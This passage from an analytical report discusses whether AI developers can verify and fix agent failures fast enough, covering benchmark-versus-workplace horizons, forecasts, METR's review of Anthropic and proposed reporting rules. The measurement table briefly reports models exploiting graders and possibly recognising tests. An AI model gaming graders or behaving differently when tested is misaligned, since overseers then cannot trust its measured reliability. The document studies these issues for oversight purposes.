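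A second review team could examine the full report of about 100 pages under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether it agreed with METR. This would test METR's judgement without giving competitors the details. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena the full report. Either option would take more time, though, and Anthropic trained two models during a single review.

Evaluators who stay inside a company could shorten the delay, because they would not have to negotiate access and learn the company's data again for each review. Anthropic has committed to hosting such evaluators, and McCandlish says METR's review, a separate project, shows why they are a good idea. Their speed would help the company most if they could report directly to the people who decide on training and releases, but the public would benefit only if they could also publish enough evidence for others to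 check.

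## The trends that would confirm or refute closure

If AI companies and evaluators published the same few measurements every few months, outsiders could test claims about closure without seeing a company's internal documents. Each measurement in this table tracks one part of the feedback loop. If forecasters record in advance which direction they expect a measurement to move, later results can show that they were wrong.

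| What to measure | Supports closure | Counts against it | Main confounder | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task length for which people have timed at least ten tasks, divided by the best model's 50% horizon | Stays above 1 | Stays below 1 from one model generation to the next | Testers may estimate human times instead of measuring them | Below 1 for METR's January 2026 suite, with five tasks of 16 hours or more. One reading |
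| Months a benchmark separates the best models, divided by months needed to build it | Above 1 | Below 1 and falling | Faulty tests can hide saturation | About 10 months of use for SWE-bench Pro and almost none for its successor. No build times in the cases above |
| Benchmark horizon divided by workplace horizon, at 80% success | Constant or falling | Rising | Staff may delegate different tasks | 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. One reading each |
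| Reliability gained per point of accuracy | The share of tasks passed every time catches up with average accuracy | Accuracy rises and the gap between the two remains | Near 100%, accuracy forces the gap to close | Gap of 1.8 to 3.8 points for leading models on simulated web services. One reading |
| Share of runs that exploit the grader | Falls on unfamiliar tests and in real use | Rises, or falls only in tests | Models may recognise tests | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model, in Gray Swan's comparison. One reading |
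| Accuracy of a model judge on work by a newer, stronger model | The judge is right more often than the agent | The judge accepts more bad work with each new agent | Easily checked tasks flatter the judge | None in the cases above |
| Days from an incident to a fix verified in use | Shorter than the time between model releases | Longer, and growing | Undiscovered incidents are missing | Four incidents with dated responses, none with a verified fix |

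These measurements can't establish closure unless someone also states an acceptable failure rate. A developer that tolerates one failure in ten tasks could close the loop with judges that would be inadequate for a developer that tolerates one in a thousand.

The best models may soon be able to do tasks much longer than any that have been timed well. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. At METR's latest doubling time, this length would grow from 40 hours to 160 in about seven months and 400 in a year. By early 2028 it would be about 620 hours, and one person would need 3.6 months of full-time work to complete one task that long. After that, the length would double before anyone could finish timing a task of the current length. Evaluators could start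 earlier, on tasks much longer than any model can do, but they would have to pay for months of work before knowing whether the tasks were any good.

Building benchmarks slowly is less of a problem, because teams can work on several at once. If a benchmark takes 12 months to build and lasts six, two teams starting six months apart could always have a usable one ready. They would also have to design tasks that no current model can do, so they couldn't find faults in the tests by using a capable agent's failed attempts, the method Dan and colleagues used on SWE-bench Pro.

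Reliability gained per point of accuracy can be a misleading measure. When accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the share of requests passed five times in a row rises from 17% to 33% for the erratic refund agent described earlier, and from 70% to 80% for the steady one. The erratic agent gains 1.6 points of reliability per point of accuracy, compared with 1 for the steady agent, although the steady agent is far more reliable throughout. A forecast should therefore also specify the remaining gap between average accuracy and the share of tasks passed every time.

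The time a developer takes to fix a fault is more informative when compared with the time between its model releases. If verifying a fix takes longer than that, the developer will finish verifying it on a model it has already replaced. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and it took 84 days just to tell the government about the Medicare incident.

### When benchmarks and workplaces diverge

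Suppose benchmark horizons double every *B* months and workplace horizons every *W* months. If the ratio between them is now *R*₀, then after *t* months it is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × 2^(*t*/*B*) / 2^(*t*/*W*) = *R*₀ × 2^(*t*(1/*B* − 1/*W*)).

When *W* is longer than *B*, the ratio doubles every 1/(1/*B* − 1/*W*) months, the time *t* at which the exponent *t*(1/*B* − 1/*W*) equals 1. With *B* = 3.6 and *W* = 7.2, this is 1/(0.278 − 0.139), or 7.2 months.

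METR's latest doubling time gives *B* = 3.6, but nobody has a good estimate of *W*. The rough 80% horizons fitted earlier to OpenAI's success rates rose from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, which implies that *W* is about 23 months. The table starts from the 16-minute horizon and keeps *B* at 3.6.

| Workplace horizon doubles every | Ratio of benchmark to workplace horizon | Workplace 80% horizon at the end of 2027 |
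|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Halves every 4.5 months | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | Constant | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| 7.2 months | Doubles every 7.2 months | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 23 months | Doubles every 4.3 months | 25 minutes |

A constant ratio would mean that agents' performance at work trails their benchmark performance by a fixed delay. At a ratio of 33, the delay is about five doublings, or 18 months, so a developer could use today's benchmark results to predict how agents will do at work 18 months from now. Benchmarks would still overstate what agents can do now, but by a known amount. If the ratio grows, the delay grows too. With *W* at 7.2 months, the delay would lengthen by half a month every month, and old comparisons between tests and work would become less useful over time.

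A growing ratio wouldn't prove that closure is impossible, because a developer could stop relying on benchmarks and measure real work directly, as OpenAI has started to do. But it would then lose the main advantage of a benchmark, that the tasks stay the same while the agents change.

The answer also depends on the success rate. OpenAI's 50% workplace horizon seems to have doubled about every five months. At that pace, the ratio at 50% would double only about every 13 months, compared with every 4.3 months for the ratio at 80%. Someone could therefore make the gap look nearly stable or rapidly widening by choosing a different success rate. Marcus complains that there are no data at 95% or 99%, which are closer to what a shop would require of its refund agent.

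Six months of data would not settle the matter either. With *W* at 7.2 months, the ratio would rise by 78% in that time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, is far wider than that increase, so a forecaster would need a trend across many models. Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves suggests a fair way to judge such a trend. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early results, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the test. Several curves still did about equally well on each measure, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

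### What the main positions predict

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to reorganise their work around a new technology and adopt it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Kapoor also worked on the study that found reliability improving more slowly than accuracy. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests in November and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

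Their position implies a large gap between benchmark results and performance at real work, but they are fairly optimistic about closure. If companies wait for evidence that agents are reliable before giving them risky work, they have time to find and repair failures. This view would be less plausible if companies handed over risky work much faster than they could check it.

OpenAI's own researchers have adopted agents quickly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that more than two-thirds of them were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. According to Infobae, total agent working time per researcher had grown 11-fold since May. But programmers at an AI company, who can test much of the work themselves, are probably the easiest people to persuade to use agents. Equally fast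 uptake in hospitals or banks would be much stronger evidence against slow adoption.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes the most specific forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than the rest of the group, gave such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

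METR's review of Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds. From METR's figures, they calculate that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for it.

The group also checked its earlier forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Their scenario was too fast, but by much less than Naam's comparison with workplace tasks suggests. Naam looks at how long a task agents can finish in real work, while the group averaged over many kinds of prediction.

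The forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead share some of the doubts about time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they say it is unclear what horizon, if any, would correspond to a fully automated programmer. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds engineers up. Their method estimates how long the gain in speed takes to double, for example from 0.5 (engineers work 1.5 times as fast) to 1 (twice as fast). This avoids needing ever longer test tasks, but it requires a good measure of the speed-up, and METR has found it increasingly hard to recruit people who will work without AI for comparison.

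Naam expects the gap between benchmarks and real work to keep growing. He would be wrong if the ratio between the two stayed constant or fell over the next year on comparable data. The ratio must fall for the AI Futures forecast to come true in the most straightforward way. For workplace agents to finish a 40-hour task 80% of the time by the end of 2027, their horizon would have to double every two months. If it instead doubled every 7.2 months, it would be only about an hour by then, a difference that even a crude classifier could detect.

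Both could be right. A company might prefer AI researchers that often fail, as long as they are fast, try many times and recognise a good result when they get one. The 80% horizon on single attempts would then stay short while research accelerated. Such a company could also have an AI researcher that outperforms people and still not know how often its results are wrong. So the arrival of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would confirm a forecast about capability without confirming closure.

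The source of new ideas may be a better early sign. OpenAI asked researchers which ideas had been central to its recent models. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports, and another said an idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a few people at one company, but asking the same question about each new model could reveal a change that task success rates miss.

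### Why one average could mislead

Closure can succeed for one kind of work and fail for another within the same agent. For example, an agent might handle 900 refunds and 100 market analyses a month, and get 18 refunds and 20 analyses wrong. With a new model, it might get only 2 refunds wrong but 30 analyses, perhaps because customers ask harder questions. Total failures would fall from 38 to 32, so the overall failure rate would improve even though analyses fail 50% more often.

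The record will look even better if the grader misses half of the faulty analyses. It will then show failures falling by 39%, from 28 under the old model to 17 under the new one, when the true fall is 16%. The work that is hardest to grade contributes least to the recorded failures, so the average is most misleading about the part of the loop most likely to be open.

Epoch AI found a similar split in measures of capability, with progress accelerating on three measures. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Averaging the four would have hidden this difference. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but it may have missed a change because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived.

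OpenAI's workplace results also vary by category. Between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Success rates differ even more across the finer categories described earlier, such as monitoring and launching training runs.

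These differences mean that people should expect a separate verdict for each kind of task. A developer could close the loop for refunds this year and still not know how to close it for research. For refunds, the grader can compare the payment with the order, so the loop depends mainly on honest agents and fast repairs. For market analyses, it depends on whether judges can recognise faulty work by agents more capable than they are. For work that takes months, developers may have too few finished tasks to measure reliability before they replace the model.

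### Who would publish the data

AI companies already publish some of these figures, and two of them want governments to require more. OpenAI said in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. It repeated the call in November, this time for indicators that companies must track and report.

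In September, Anthropic made its own proposal to measure three things, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself*: how much of the next model AI builds, how well people can oversee and interrupt agents on the company's systems, and the resources that go into more capable models. Anthropic's policy framework adds duties that governments could impose, such as publishing risk reports.

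Nobody collects such data systematically yet. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in their RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, that neither the leading AI companies nor the leading hardware vendors regularly report how much research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas.

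Outsiders would learn little about closure even from full reporting on those three points, because they describe how quickly AI research is changing and don't include a count of mistakes. Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its research and development. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. The percentage could rise because Claude is more reliable or because staff are more willing to let it try.

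Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has also suggested using perplexity to judge how fast AI should develop. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies can calculate it cheaply and without a human grader, but a model that predicts text better may still pay the wrong refund.

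Companies would also need to agree on definitions, or two of them could comply with the same rule and still publish figures that nobody can compare. The Los Angeles Times reports that some call any contribution by AI to a better model "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job alone.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a way for Epoch AI and others to track the automation of AI research, modelled on a US database of what people do in each occupation. It divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI has already sorted its agents' output this way and found that by August high-level planning was still a minimal part of it. If every company used these categories, outsiders could correct success rates for changes in the mix of tasks. However, the categories are broad,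 since launching a training run and monitoring one would both seem to count as running.

A reporting rule could test closure only if it required different numbers from the ones companies have volunteered. For each kind of work, a company would report how many tasks its agents attempted, how many had an unknown outcome, and how often its grader disagreed with experts on a random sample. For each serious incident, it would report the dates when the incident happened, when the company noticed it, and when someone confirmed the fix in use. Companies could report all of this without publishing the research methods that Anthropic wanted to protect when it redacted METR's report.

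Companies would also have a reason to make a mandatory indicator look good. They could grade uncertain outcomes more generously or move risky tasks into another category. An outside evaluator could limit this by grading a random sample of the same tasks before seeing the company's verdicts.
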